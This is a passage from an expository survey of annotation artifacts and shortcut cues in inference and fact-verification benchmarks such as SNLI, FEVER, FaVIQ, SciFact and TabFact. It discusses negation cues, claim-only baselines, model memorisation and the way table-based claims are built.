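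Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. With three labels of equal size, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences, "asleep" 0.91 over 43 and "sleeping" 0.88 over 108. In a dataset whose hypotheses were simplified photo captions that people labelled afterwards, the most predictive words scored much lower, mostly between 0.5 and 0.67. Much of the problem seems to come from workers knowing which label they are writing for.

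These patterns persist because the datasets are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) counted two-word phrases in human-written inference data and found that every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, and only 1,521 (0.7%) were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model that learns from this data is therefore trained on few negated sentences that are true. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the link between negation and contradiction is absent from text that people produce under more natural conditions.

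The best-known case in claim verification is FEVER, whose claims crowd workers wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ranked its two-word phrases by LMI. Most of the phrases at the top of the list for refuted claims are negative:

| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set | LMI in training set (millionths) |
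|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% | 1,478 |
| yet to | 90% | 96% | 721 |
| refused to | 87% | 97% | 638 |
| failed to | 88% | 96% | 613 |
| only ever | 86% | 82% | 526 |
| to be | 50% | 65% | 438 |
| unable to | 88% | 95% | 369 |

Only about 20% of the training claims are refuted, so a claim containing "did not" is roughly four times as likely to have that label as the average training claim. In the development set, which developers use to check a trained model, one third of the claims are refuted. The LMI values look tiny because Schuster and colleagues counted phrases rather than claims. "To be" is on the list mostly because it is common.

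Most of the phrases on this list don't contain the word "not". "Refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" also negate a claim, and a worker who wants to falsify "He played for the Lakers" can use any of them. The cues for supported claims were less stable. Claims with "at least" were labeled supported 72% of the time in the training set but only 48% of the time in the development set. Schuster and colleagues estimated that phrases that predict the label could bias about 34% of the refuted claims in the development set.

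### Claims made from questions

Conversion doesn't rely on workers to invent false sentences on request, so it should also avoid their wording habits. Demszky and colleagues tested this by repeating the PMI analysis on their 2,000 claims from MovieQA. The top words for claims from right answers were "find", "take", "years", "son" and "shoot". For claims from wrong answers, they were "all", "police", "york", "car" and "can". Neither list includes a negation or shows much of a pattern, and a claim's length had little or no relation to its label.

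This fits how multiple-choice questions work. The wrong options have to resemble the right one, or the test would be too easy, and they can be turned into false claims without the "not" that inverting a "yes" answer requires. However, the result covers only one dataset, and top-five lists leave out weaker cues.

Park, Min and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale with FaVIQ, a dataset of 188,000 claims that a T5 model wrote from search-engine questions. The top phrases for refuted claims in FEVER were "is only", "only a", "incapable of", "is not", "was only" and "is incapable". FaVIQ's top phrases included no obvious negations, and the LMI scores of its 100 most predictive phrases were much lower. The researchers also read 30 refuted claims from each dataset. In FEVER, 30% relied on negation and another 13% on an antonym, while 60% of the FaVIQ claims confused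 two closely related people, events or properties.

The part of FaVIQ that swaps answers between two readings of a question avoids word cues almost by design. If a film was shot in 2000 and released in 2001, the question of when it was made gives four claims:

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed in | True | False |
| Released in | False | True |

Each reading and each answer appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, so no word from either can predict the label on its own. The phrases that remain slightly predictive, such as "started in" and "the episode", probably come from how T5 worded the claims or from uneven sampling.

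A phrase with high LMI doesn't always predict the label well. In the claims of Thorne and colleagues, "there is" appears in about 10% of claims and has a high LMI for supported claims. The labels of claims containing it have an entropy of 0.86 bits, where 1 bit would be an even split between supported and refuted. That corresponds to about 72% supported, only slightly more than the 68.6% for all claims. Stronger cues such as "has never" were already in BoolQ and remained after the rewriting, but together they affected less than 2% of the dataset.

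Careful instructions can also keep hand-written claims fairly free of wording that predicts the label. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that uses tables as well as text, reports no strong link between the words of a claim and its verdict.

### Length, numbers and the style of machine answers

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label, though it is harder to notice than negation. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI had a median length of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral. Crowd workers seem to have made entailed sentences by deleting words and neutral ones by adding details.

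In a converted benchmark, claim length can predict the label when the true and false answers come from different sources. Suppose the answer key gives names in the form "Harbour", while the seed model that supplies the false answers writes them in the form "the Harbour line, which serves the old port". If the rewriter keeps the extra words, long claims will tend to be false. This is less likely with multiple-choice exams, where the same author writes the right and wrong answers.

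The second part of FaVIQ probably contains a format cue. Its true claims use recorded answers, and its false claims use wrong answers from a question-answering model. Among the most predictive phrases for supported claims are "out on", "released on" and "on october", while those for refuted claims include "out in", "released in" and "was 2015". Apparently the model gave just a year, rather than a full date, more often than the recorded answers did. The pattern is not perfect, since "on september" predicts refuted claims, and the phrases' scores are low. But a verifier could learn to treat a claim that a film was "released in 2015" as less likely to be true than a claim that it was "released on" a particular day. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have biased this part, and treat it as extra data.

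Rounding can predict the label in the same way. Suppose that 50 true ferry claims all give round thousands, like the answer key, while 30 of 50 false ones give unrounded numbers such as 91,180. The rule "an unrounded number means false" gets 80 of the 100 claims right, as many as negation did in the earlier example. Currency signs, decimal places and "million" written as a word or as zeros could also predict the label if the answer key and the models write them differently.

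These cues should matter more now that language models write most converted claims, but published counts for claims written by 2025 or 2026 models are hard to find. The 2025 phrase counts above describe sentences that people wrote, and T5 is far weaker than current models. A stronger model may well reduce differences in style if the builder asks for one format throughout. It can't remove a negation cue that comes from the balance of answers, because it has to put "not" where the meaning requires it.

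### What word counts miss

The rounding cue would not show up in an ordinary word count. Each of the 30 unrounded numbers may occur only once, which would give each an LMI of 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. The cue is whether a number is rounded, so an analyst has to suspect it and group the numbers accordingly before counting.

Grammar can also predict the label. Poliak and colleagues studied a dataset made by swapping single words in sentences, where a false version of "That is the way the system works" might end in "the system creations". Few frequent words gave away the label, but a model given only the hypotheses still did better than always choosing the more common label. Among sentences the model judged correctly, 88% of 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that were not entailed. Converting questions and answers into claims could produce the same cue when a wrong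 answer doesn't fit its question, as in "The three lines carried Harbour passengers", which is recognisably false without the table.

Combinations of words can also predict a label even when the individual words do not. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-line example from sentiment analysis, the task of telling praise from criticism. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so each word's score is zero, but a model that memorises the four pairs labels them all correctly. It would misjudge "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

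The film claims in FaVIQ have the same structure. No single word marks "filmed in 2001" as false, but a model that has memorized when the film was shot can label the claim without the evidence. Word counts can't detect when a model uses memorized facts, or even common sense. Poliak and colleagues describe a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a model can label using only common knowledge about experts and campaigns.

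Small benchmarks add a statistical problem. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that takes account of how often a word occurs. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs *n* times counts as a cue if the share of its occurrences under one label is above

1/2 + *z* / (2√*n*)

where *z* depends on how strict the test is. The researchers checked 28,000 words at once, which calls for a *z* of about 5 to avoid false alarms. A word that occurs 10,000 times then needs a share of only 52.5%, but one that occurs 100 times needs 75%. The negation in the 100-claim example occurs 50 times with a share of 80%, and the threshold is about 85%, so this test would miss it. Someone who suspected negation from the start could test that one cue with a much lower *z*, and would find it easily. In a benchmark of a few hundred claims, it makes more sense to test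 a short list of likely cues than to search the whole vocabulary.

### Which correlations count as artifacts

Gardner and colleagues argue that if a task is meant to test language understanding, any correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact. Their example is "amazing", which tends to appear in positive film reviews. A competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can be negated or used sarcastically. The correlation therefore reflects how reviewers write, and a test of understanding should contain "amazing" equally often under both labels.

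They model such correlations as the result of selective rejection. The model starts with an unbiased supply of claims in which a word is equally common under both labels. The collector discards a share *r* of the examples that combine the word with one of the labels, and draws replacements. The other label then accounts for 1 / (2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with the word. To get the 80% in the negation example, the collector would have to discard three quarters of the true claims with a negation. Collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

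By this standard, artifacts are widespread. In SNLI, the test flagged even ordinary words, linking "for" and "to" with neutral sentences and "there" and "near" with entailment. To find out whether such words influence models, the researchers trained ALBERT, a small model from around 2020, on SNLI and then gave it single words. Its predicted probability of entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. For contradiction, the difference was 12.5 points. Because the experiment used an older model and unnatural one-word inputs, it provides little evidence about how a current model handles a whole claim.

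The test also flagged many words in BoolQ's questions as leaning towards "yes". Label imbalance may explain part of this, since the test compares each word's share of "yes" labels with 50%, and most of the claims that Thorne and colleagues made from BoolQ are supported.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) objects that the standard treats harmless and harmful correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will appear more often in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein shows that every word is uninformative only if several probabilities balance exactly, which will almost never happen in real language. He concludes that someone who knows the task has to pick out the harmful correlations, and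 that the best targets are words like "pizza", which predict the label even though replacing them would not change it.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) similarly distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Negation is necessary, because nobody can judge "The differential will not grow" without noticing the "not", but it isn't enough on its own to determine the answer. Changing the director's name should therefore leave a model's answer the same, whereas deleting "not" should often change it, and a model that learned to ignore negation would be worse.

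Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the standard for the sake of argument and reason that if single words can mislead a model, pairs and longer phrases can too, so a dataset builder would have to balance those as well. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn from. They add that some correlations are useful background knowledge, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift, and that a model needs such defaults when the context is incomplete.

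The replies are convincing about language in general, and nobody can build a benchmark in which every word is neutral. They are less convincing as a defence of converted claims, because a verifier has to judge these by the evidence alone, and background knowledge should therefore be controlled for. "Approximately", rounding and date formats are clear artifacts by Eisenstein's criterion, since changing them usually does not change the label.

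Deleting "not" from a claim about the drug reverses its label, so the word is necessary in the sense of Joshi and colleagues. But how well "not" predicts falsehood across the benchmark depends on the share of "yes" answers in the source. Adding enough questions with the answer "no" could make "not" predict truth instead, without changing the wording, evidence or label of any existing claim. The correlation is therefore an artifact of how the dataset was built, even though the word is necessary.

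## Experiments that hide the evidence from the model

Counting words detects only the cues that researchers think to count. A classifier trained on the claims and their labels, without the evidence, can also learn cues that nobody suspected, whether a single word, a combination of words or a habit of rounding numbers.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure. The experimenter removes part of the input from every training and test example, then trains and tests a new model on what remains. With the ferry claims, such a classifier would learn that "approximately" marks a false claim, and would score above 50% on claims it had not seen. The training and test claims must come from different questions, because otherwise the classifier can memorize the labels. Thorne and colleagues found that BoolQ's original training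 and test questions overlapped, so they split their claims so that no Wikipedia page contributed to both parts.

The other way to run a claim-only experiment is to give a language model the claim without the evidence and ask for a label. The model hasn't been trained on the benchmark, so it can't have learned that "approximately" appears only in false claims, but it may have learned the relevant facts elsewhere. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, treat checking claims this way as a skill worth developing, since a model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is can check a claim about its location without a search. In a benchmark meant to test reading, this knowledge is a problem because the model can label claims correctly without using the evidence.

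The two experiments overlap somewhat, because most classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which also remembers some facts. A classifier that only weighs the words of a claim has no such memory. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, trained one of these and also prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. They used four datasets: AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checking websites), SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateCheck (social-media posts about the climate) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims paired with Wikipedia sentences). The macro-F1 scores without evidence were:

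| Dataset | Random guessing | Word classifier, trained on claims | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 44.8 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 17.5 |

On ClimateCheck, the word classifier beat guessing by 27 points, while Llama beat guessing by only 12, so much of the cue must be in this dataset's particular wording. Llama did better than the classifier on AVeriTeC, plausibly because its training data may have included fact-checkers' published verdicts on these claims. Llama scored below chance on ClimateFEVER because it marked over 85% of the claims as refuted, although fewer than 20% have that label. A low score from prompting can therefore reflect a model's bias toward one label, so it isn't reliable evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcut cues.

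### FaVIQ

FaVIQ is the most useful dataset for seeing how the source of false claims affects a claim-only score, because its two sets take their wrong answers from different sources. Park and colleagues built both sets from real Google queries with the same rewriting model. The dataset's giveaway phrases were much weaker than FEVER's.

The swapped set has 25,956 claims built from ambiguous queries. An earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had split each query into distinct readings with an answer for each. Park and colleagues took two readings per query and swapped their answers to get the false claims. For a film shot in 2000 and released in 2001, the false claims are that it was shot in 2001 and released in 2000. The swap balances every word of the readings and answers across the two labels.

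When the evidence is hidden, only the combination of an answer with an interpretation of the question can help a model judge a FaVIQ claim. The model may remember the facts, or the answer may be of the wrong type. For example, one false claim gives "Tyler, the Creator", a rapper's name, as the title of a song, so many readers could reject it without looking anything up. Three of the 30 refuted claims that the researchers examined across FaVIQ had an answer of the wrong type.

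The model-answer set is much larger, with 162,420 claims made from ordinary questions. Its false claims use answers from DPR, a system that fetches Wikipedia passages, combined with a model that picks out a phrase as the answer. Park and colleagues chose each answer at random from the top 50, because the highest-ranked answer that differed from the recorded one often turned out to be correct. In checks of 50 examples, this cut the share of accidentally correct answers from 14% to 2%. They also trained a small model to discard answers that meant the same as the recorded one.

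This fix probably made the false claims easier to spot, because an answer ranked thirtieth is not only less likely to be right than one ranked first but also less likely to sound plausible. Each question appears in about as many true claims as false ones, so any cue must come from how well the answer fits the question or from the form of the answer, such as a year in place of a full date.

Three native speakers checked 300 claims, with search engines allowed. They found all the claims comprehensible and agreed with 95.0% of the recorded labels, compared with 91.2% for FEVER. Agreement was 92.7% on the swapped set and 97.3% on the model-answer set. If each set supplied half the sample, they disagreed with 11 labels in the swapped set and 4 in the model-answer set, a difference that could be due to chance. The swapped set may also have more wrong labels, or its claims may be harder for people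 to judge because both answers in a swap are true of something closely related.

Park and colleagues then trained BART, a language model from around 2020, with and without passages from Wikipedia. TF-IDF, the simpler of the two search methods, finds passages by matching words. The table gives test accuracy:

| Input | FaVIQ, swapped | FaVIQ, model answers | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51.3% | 59.4% | 79% |
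| Claim and TF-IDF passages | 63.0% | 71.2% | 87% |
| Claim and DPR passages | 64.9% | 74.6% | 90% |

Random guessing on the 4,688 swapped test claims would score between 48.6% and 51.4% in 95 cases out of 100, so 51.3% is no evidence of a cue. The 59.4% score is far outside that range. A classifier could reach it by reliably labeling about 19% of the claims correctly and guessing the rest. The best score on FEVER is 25 points higher than the best on the swapped set, but the claim-only scores already differ by 28 points, so FEVER's advantage is present even without a passage.

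The BART classifier that scored 79% on FEVER without evidence scored only 51.9% on FaVIQ's swapped set and 51.1% on its model answers, also without evidence. A claim-only classifier trained on FaVIQ scored 48.3% on FEVER. If the 79% came from facts BART remembered from the text it read before its training on FEVER, the classifier should also have done well on FaVIQ, which is about Wikipedia facts too. The low scores are what one would expect if it had learned an artifact of FEVER's claims.

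### SciFact's hand-written negations

The same experiment can compare false claims written by people with false claims written by a program. *Fact or Fiction* (2020), which introduced SciFact, reports 44.5% accuracy for a model that saw only the claim and 75.7% for the same model when it also saw the relevant sentences. The model chose among three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. The paper describes the low claim-only score as "some reassurance" that writing the negations by hand added no obvious artifacts.

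Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had a model write claims from sentences in scientific papers, then made false versions of these claims with a method called KBIN. KBIN finds a medical term in the claim, looks up related terms of the same type in a medical database, and keeps the 20 closest. It inserts each one into the claim, using a language model to choose the most fluent wording. A second model, trained on natural language inference data, then picks the candidate that most strongly contradicts the original. In one claim, KBIN replaced "prevents constitutive stimulation" with "accelerates constitutive stimulation".

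Wright and colleagues trained one claim-only model on SciFact's hand-written claims and another on generated claims, then tested both on SciFact's development set. The first scored well above random guessing and above always choosing the most common label, while the second scored close to random. They conclude that the generated claims contain fewer artifacts, but note that the two kinds of claim may differ in other ways and that the model's pretraining data may have included some of SciFact's content. Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, includes the same experiment.

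This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the test claims were hand-written in both cases. If KBIN's claims contain cues, a model trained on them would learn those cues, which would not help it on SciFact. The classifier trained on FEVER fell in this way, from 79% to about 51% on FaVIQ. KBIN could well have its own cues, since its last step relies on a model trained on MultiNLI, whose contradictions contain many giveaway words. A fair comparison would also test the second model on unseen generated claims.

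Annotators compared 100 KBIN negations with the original claims and could understand 93 of them. They judged 15 definitely false if the original was true, 75 possibly true, and 3 definitely true. SciFact separates refuted claims from unsettled ones, so 78 of the 93 would be doubtful as refutations there, though most would be correctly marked "not entailed" if there were only two labels. A classifier can't learn what refuted claims look like from examples that mostly aren't refuted, so label noise may explain part of the near-random score.

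More recent measurements favour the 2020 reading of the hand-written negations. Two small language models that Usmanova and colleagues trained on SciFact's claims alone reached about 46% accuracy, close to the original 44.5% and well above the 33% for guessing. The scores for each label reveal where the advantage came from:

| Claim-only model on SciFact | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, not enough information |
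|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.1 | 30.6 | 35.8 |
| Word classifier | 36.7 | 19.4 | 62.8 |
| Longformer | 46.6 | 29.0 | 55.8 |

Without seeing the evidence, the models were good at recognising claims that it neither supports nor refutes, perhaps by topic, but no better than chance at recognising refuted ones. The wording of the claims does contain clues to the label, but apparently not in the negations people wrote.

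### Current models without the evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, prompted five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on three established benchmarks. One of them was HoVer, which Park and colleagues list among the benchmarks made from question-answering data. *HoVer* (2020) tests "many-hop" verification, where a claim depends on facts from several Wikipedia pages. The models chose between two labels, first from the claim alone and then with the correct evidence:

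| Benchmark | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy with evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 53–64% | 61–65% | 1–10 |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% | 14–20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% | 1–8 |

Showing the models the evidence raised their scores only slightly on HoVer and ClimateFEVER. The models already did well without it on ClimateFEVER, but did poorly on HoVer even when they had it. The small gain on HoVer therefore shows that these models had trouble combining the facts, or that some labels are wrong, not that the claims can be judged without evidence. A small difference between the scores with and without evidence suggests that evidence is unnecessary only if the score with evidence is high.

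The ClimateFEVER scores need a correction for label imbalance. The reported precision and recall imply that about 72% of the claims have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would match the weakest model's accuracy. The models still contain some knowledge about the climate, because their macro-F1 was 71 to 78, while always giving the same label would score about 42.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% here but only 24% in the study by Usmanova and colleagues, who also used ClimateFEVER claims without evidence, but with four labels instead of two. They also count 7,675 claims, five times the 1,535 that Thorne and colleagues list for the dataset, apparently because each claim comes with five evidence sentences. If so, the same claim can appear with several different labels, and no claim-only model could get them all right. A claim-only score from prompting is therefore hard to interpret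 without the exact labels and prompt.

Stronger models know more, and this is clearest on AVeriTeC. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2% accuracy without evidence for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 52.0% for the small Qwen3-4B. Nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" might have done better. Usmanova and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 from ClimateCheck, using the same prompt under three conditions:

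| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages found by a simple search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The correct evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged 51 of the 63 claims (81.0%) correctly without evidence and 55 with the correct evidence. On ClimateCheck, the correct evidence raised the number of correct judgments from 38 to 39. The samples are small, and the 81.0% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Even so, a benchmark made of well-documented claims can hardly measure how well a model like this reads evidence.

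Memorization also changes how FaVIQ's 51.3% should be interpreted in 2026. The swapped set left BART with no cues to learn, but a current model may well have memorized when a well-known film was shot and when it was released. It could then classify many of these claims without evidence, even though their wording contains no cues. Older benchmarks can no longer be checked without this risk because, as Bernardelle and colleagues point out, no instruction-following model predates the three benchmarks they used.

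Builders can limit this problem by choosing obscure subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues made claims from PopQA, a question-answering dataset that measures each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They wanted to test how well models judge claims about rarely viewed subjects, but a builder could use the same view counts to leave out popular ones.

Claim-only scores of current models are hard to find for claims made from yes/no questions. In the claims that Thorne and colleagues made from BoolQ, supported claims far outnumber refuted ones, which helps a model that guesses. But 15% of the claims have both supporting and refuting sections in the same Wikipedia article. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true of Britain and false of the United States. If a benchmark includes both sections as separate test items, a model that sees only the claim must get one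 of them wrong, whatever it remembers.

### When a claim-only model scores well

A high claim-only score shows that a model can get many labels right without the evidence, but not that a verifier trained on the same data ignores the evidence when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested for this on SNLI, the dataset of hypotheses written for photo captions. Their RoBERTa model, from 2019, scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both the premise and the hypothesis.

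They selected examples that were likely to contain a cue, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled them correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A second person labelled each edited pair without seeing the old or the intended label. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

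The full model's accuracy on 50 examples of each change was:

| Original label | Now entailed | Now neutral | Now contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradicted | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa also got 75 to 76% right on 300 edited examples from a related task. It clearly used the premise, even though its training data was full of cues. But the paper's title is slightly too strong, because the average in the table is 73%, 18 points below the model's usual accuracy, and in one cell the model was wrong more often than right. That cell fits a known cue in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to include extra details. The model seems to have still treated a detail as a sign of neutrality after the new premise had confirmed it. Some of the drop could also come from the edited premises being harder to understand.

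More recently, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.0% on AVeriTeC without evidence, but only 38.1% when given poor search results. It could have kept the higher score by ignoring the passages. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct readings of bad evidence. If the passages don't settle a claim, "not enough evidence" is the right verdict on those passages, but the recorded label depends on other evidence that the model didn't have.

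Srikanth and Rudinger changed the label and kept the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does the reverse for models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue. For the ferry claims, a researcher could delete "approximately" from "The three lines carried approximately 91,000 passengers" and check whether the verifier starts to accept the claim.

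Subtracting one score from the other is a poor substitute for such edits. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* explains for a similar comparison, the difference combines two quantities:

accuracy with evidence − accuracy without evidence = gains − losses

Gains are the claims that a model gets right only with the evidence, and losses are those it gets right only without it. The four-claim difference for Claude Opus 4.8 could come from four gains and no losses or from ten gains and six losses, so the evidence could have changed the outcome for four claims or for sixteen. Studies that measure how much the evidence matters should therefore report both gains and losses.

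### When a claim-only model scores at chance

A chance-level score when the evidence is hidden does not rule out shortcut cues, because a cue may involve the claim and the evidence together. Feng and colleagues showed this with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis appeared equally often under all three labels, so no hypothesis-only model could beat chance, even though the premise contained the label.

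A test with only the premise would catch this, so they built another version that both tests miss. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and only the pair identified the label. Here is a simplified version with two labels:

| | Claim contains C | Claim contains D |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence contains A | Entailed | Not entailed |
| Evidence contains B | Not entailed | Entailed |

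Each code word appears equally often with both labels. A model given only the claim or only the evidence therefore cannot exceed 50% accuracy, while a model given both can reach 100% without any language understanding.

Real data contains weaker cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model solved 15% of the examples it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The word doesn't show whether the boy is crying, but children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicted contradiction.

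Converted benchmarks can easily acquire a similar cue from the way the builder selects evidence. For each FaVIQ claim, Park and colleagues searched Wikipedia with the original question and took the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. They supply these passages mainly for training, and judged 70 of 100 to be suitable evidence. Suppose a builder used such passages as test evidence and always chose them by the correct answer. The answer in every true claim would then appear in its passage, while the answer in a false claim often would not. If it were missing for 60% of the false claims, a program that only checked whether the answer appeared would get all the true claims and 60% of the false ones right. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its accuracy would be 80%, while a model that saw only the claims could still score 51%.

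Builders can test for this cue by giving the claim-only classifier one extra input that indicates whether the claim's answer appears in the evidence. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such cue in advance, because a complete list would amount to a set of rules for solving the task.

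## Claims built from tables and databases

Looking for a claim's answer in the evidence works poorly with tables, because a total or an average usually isn't in any cell. Someone has to calculate it, so the label depends on how they do it. The ferry company's Harbour line, for example, grew from 12,480 passengers in 2022 to 15,930 in 2023, an increase of 3,450. Dividing the increase by the 2022 figure gives the correct growth rate, 27.6%, but it is easy to divide by the 2023 figure by mistake and get 21.7%. The wording of a claim that used 21.7% wouldn't show the error.

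Rounding can make a true claim look false. The three lines carried 82,030 passengers in 2022, or 82,000 to the nearest thousand. If the company printed its table in whole thousands, the lines would show 41, 28 and 12, which add up to 81, so a true claim of 82,000 wouldn't match the table. Units and captions also affect which claims a table can settle. If the caption were "April to September only", the table wouldn't settle any claim about the whole year.

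When claims are built from a database, a query calculates the answer, and a mistake in the query carries over to every claim made from its result. Builders of table benchmarks have mostly worked on the wording of their claims and done less to check the answers those claims are based on.

### TabFact's rewritten statements

For *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers first wrote true statements, earning 45 cents for five simple ones, each about a single row, and 75 cents for five harder ones that required counting, ranking or averaging over several rows.

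Workers then rewrote true statements as false ones. To avoid wording that would reveal which statements were false, they had to keep the style and length of the original and couldn't simply add "not" or "never". In one table of California elections, a true statement says that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton were both re-elected. The false version replaces Burton with George Paul Miller, who had lost his party's renomination, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. True and false statements both average 13.8 words.

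The researchers read one random statement from each batch of five and could reject the whole batch. They also paid workers five cents a statement to look for mistakes, vagueness and claims that the table didn't settle. This second check removed about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones, so rewriting seems to have produced faulty statements more often than writing from scratch. The researchers didn't include a third label for unsettled claims because annotators tended to confuse these with false ones.

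To measure agreement, five workers relabelled each of 1,000 statements. The researchers report a kappa of 0.75, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is about 50%, so a kappa of 0.75 means two workers agreed about 87.5% of the time. On a separate set of about 2,000 statements, the majority vote of five workers matched the recorded label 92.1% of the time. The other 8% must be a mix of wrong labels, ambiguous statements and mistakes by the majority, in unknown proportions.

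The researchers also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the statements without their tables. It scored 50.5% on the test set, with 51.0% on the simple statements and 50.1% on the harder ones. A claim-only model scored 79% on FEVER, whose claims crowd workers also wrote, so the rewriting rules seem to have worked. However, a version of BERT that was given the tables, as a string of cells joined by markers, scored only 50.4%. A chance-level score from BERT can therefore mean that training failed. Testing a second type of classifier without the tables would have made the result more convincing.

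TabFact is no longer hard. In 2019, the best models scored about 65%. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) reports scores of up to 91.2% for GPT-4o on 400 statements. The majority vote of five workers matched the labels about as often, so wrong labels could now account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

The same test is harder to interpret on other table datasets. On FEVEROUS, the open models that Bernardelle and colleagues prompted without evidence scored 61 to 64%, compared with 50.5% for BERT on TabFact. However, *SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 56% of FEVEROUS claims are supported and 39% refuted, with the rest unverifiable. If only the first two labels count, always answering "supported" would score about 59%, so the models beat that by just 2 to 5 points, assuming their test claims had the same balance. The two scores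 also aren't directly comparable because BERT was trained on TabFact's claims, while the open models had no training on FEVEROUS's. Memorised facts could matter more for InfoTabS, which uses Wikipedia info-boxes as evidence, because these boxes list the best-known facts about their subjects.

### SciTab and its second reading

Lu and colleagues wanted claims that people had made for their own purposes, so they took them from computer science papers. A graduate student went through 1,301 descriptions of tables and picked out 872 claims worth checking. To get false claims, the researchers used InstructGPT, a 2022 model, to reverse the meaning of each claim with as few edits as possible. They also used it to write new claims based on each table. These often included information that wasn't in the table, and the claims that did became candidates for the third label, "not enough info".

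Twelve computer science students then checked the claims, with two students assigned to each. They judged whether the table alone supported the original claim, refuted the reversed version, or neither supported nor refuted the new claim. Kappa was 0.630 for the false claims and 0.719 for the unverifiable ones. Lu and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, but if chance agreement was about 50%, pairs of trained students still disagreed on roughly 19% of the false claims and 14% of the unverifiable ones. Two of the researchers reviewed the annotations and resolved the problems they found.

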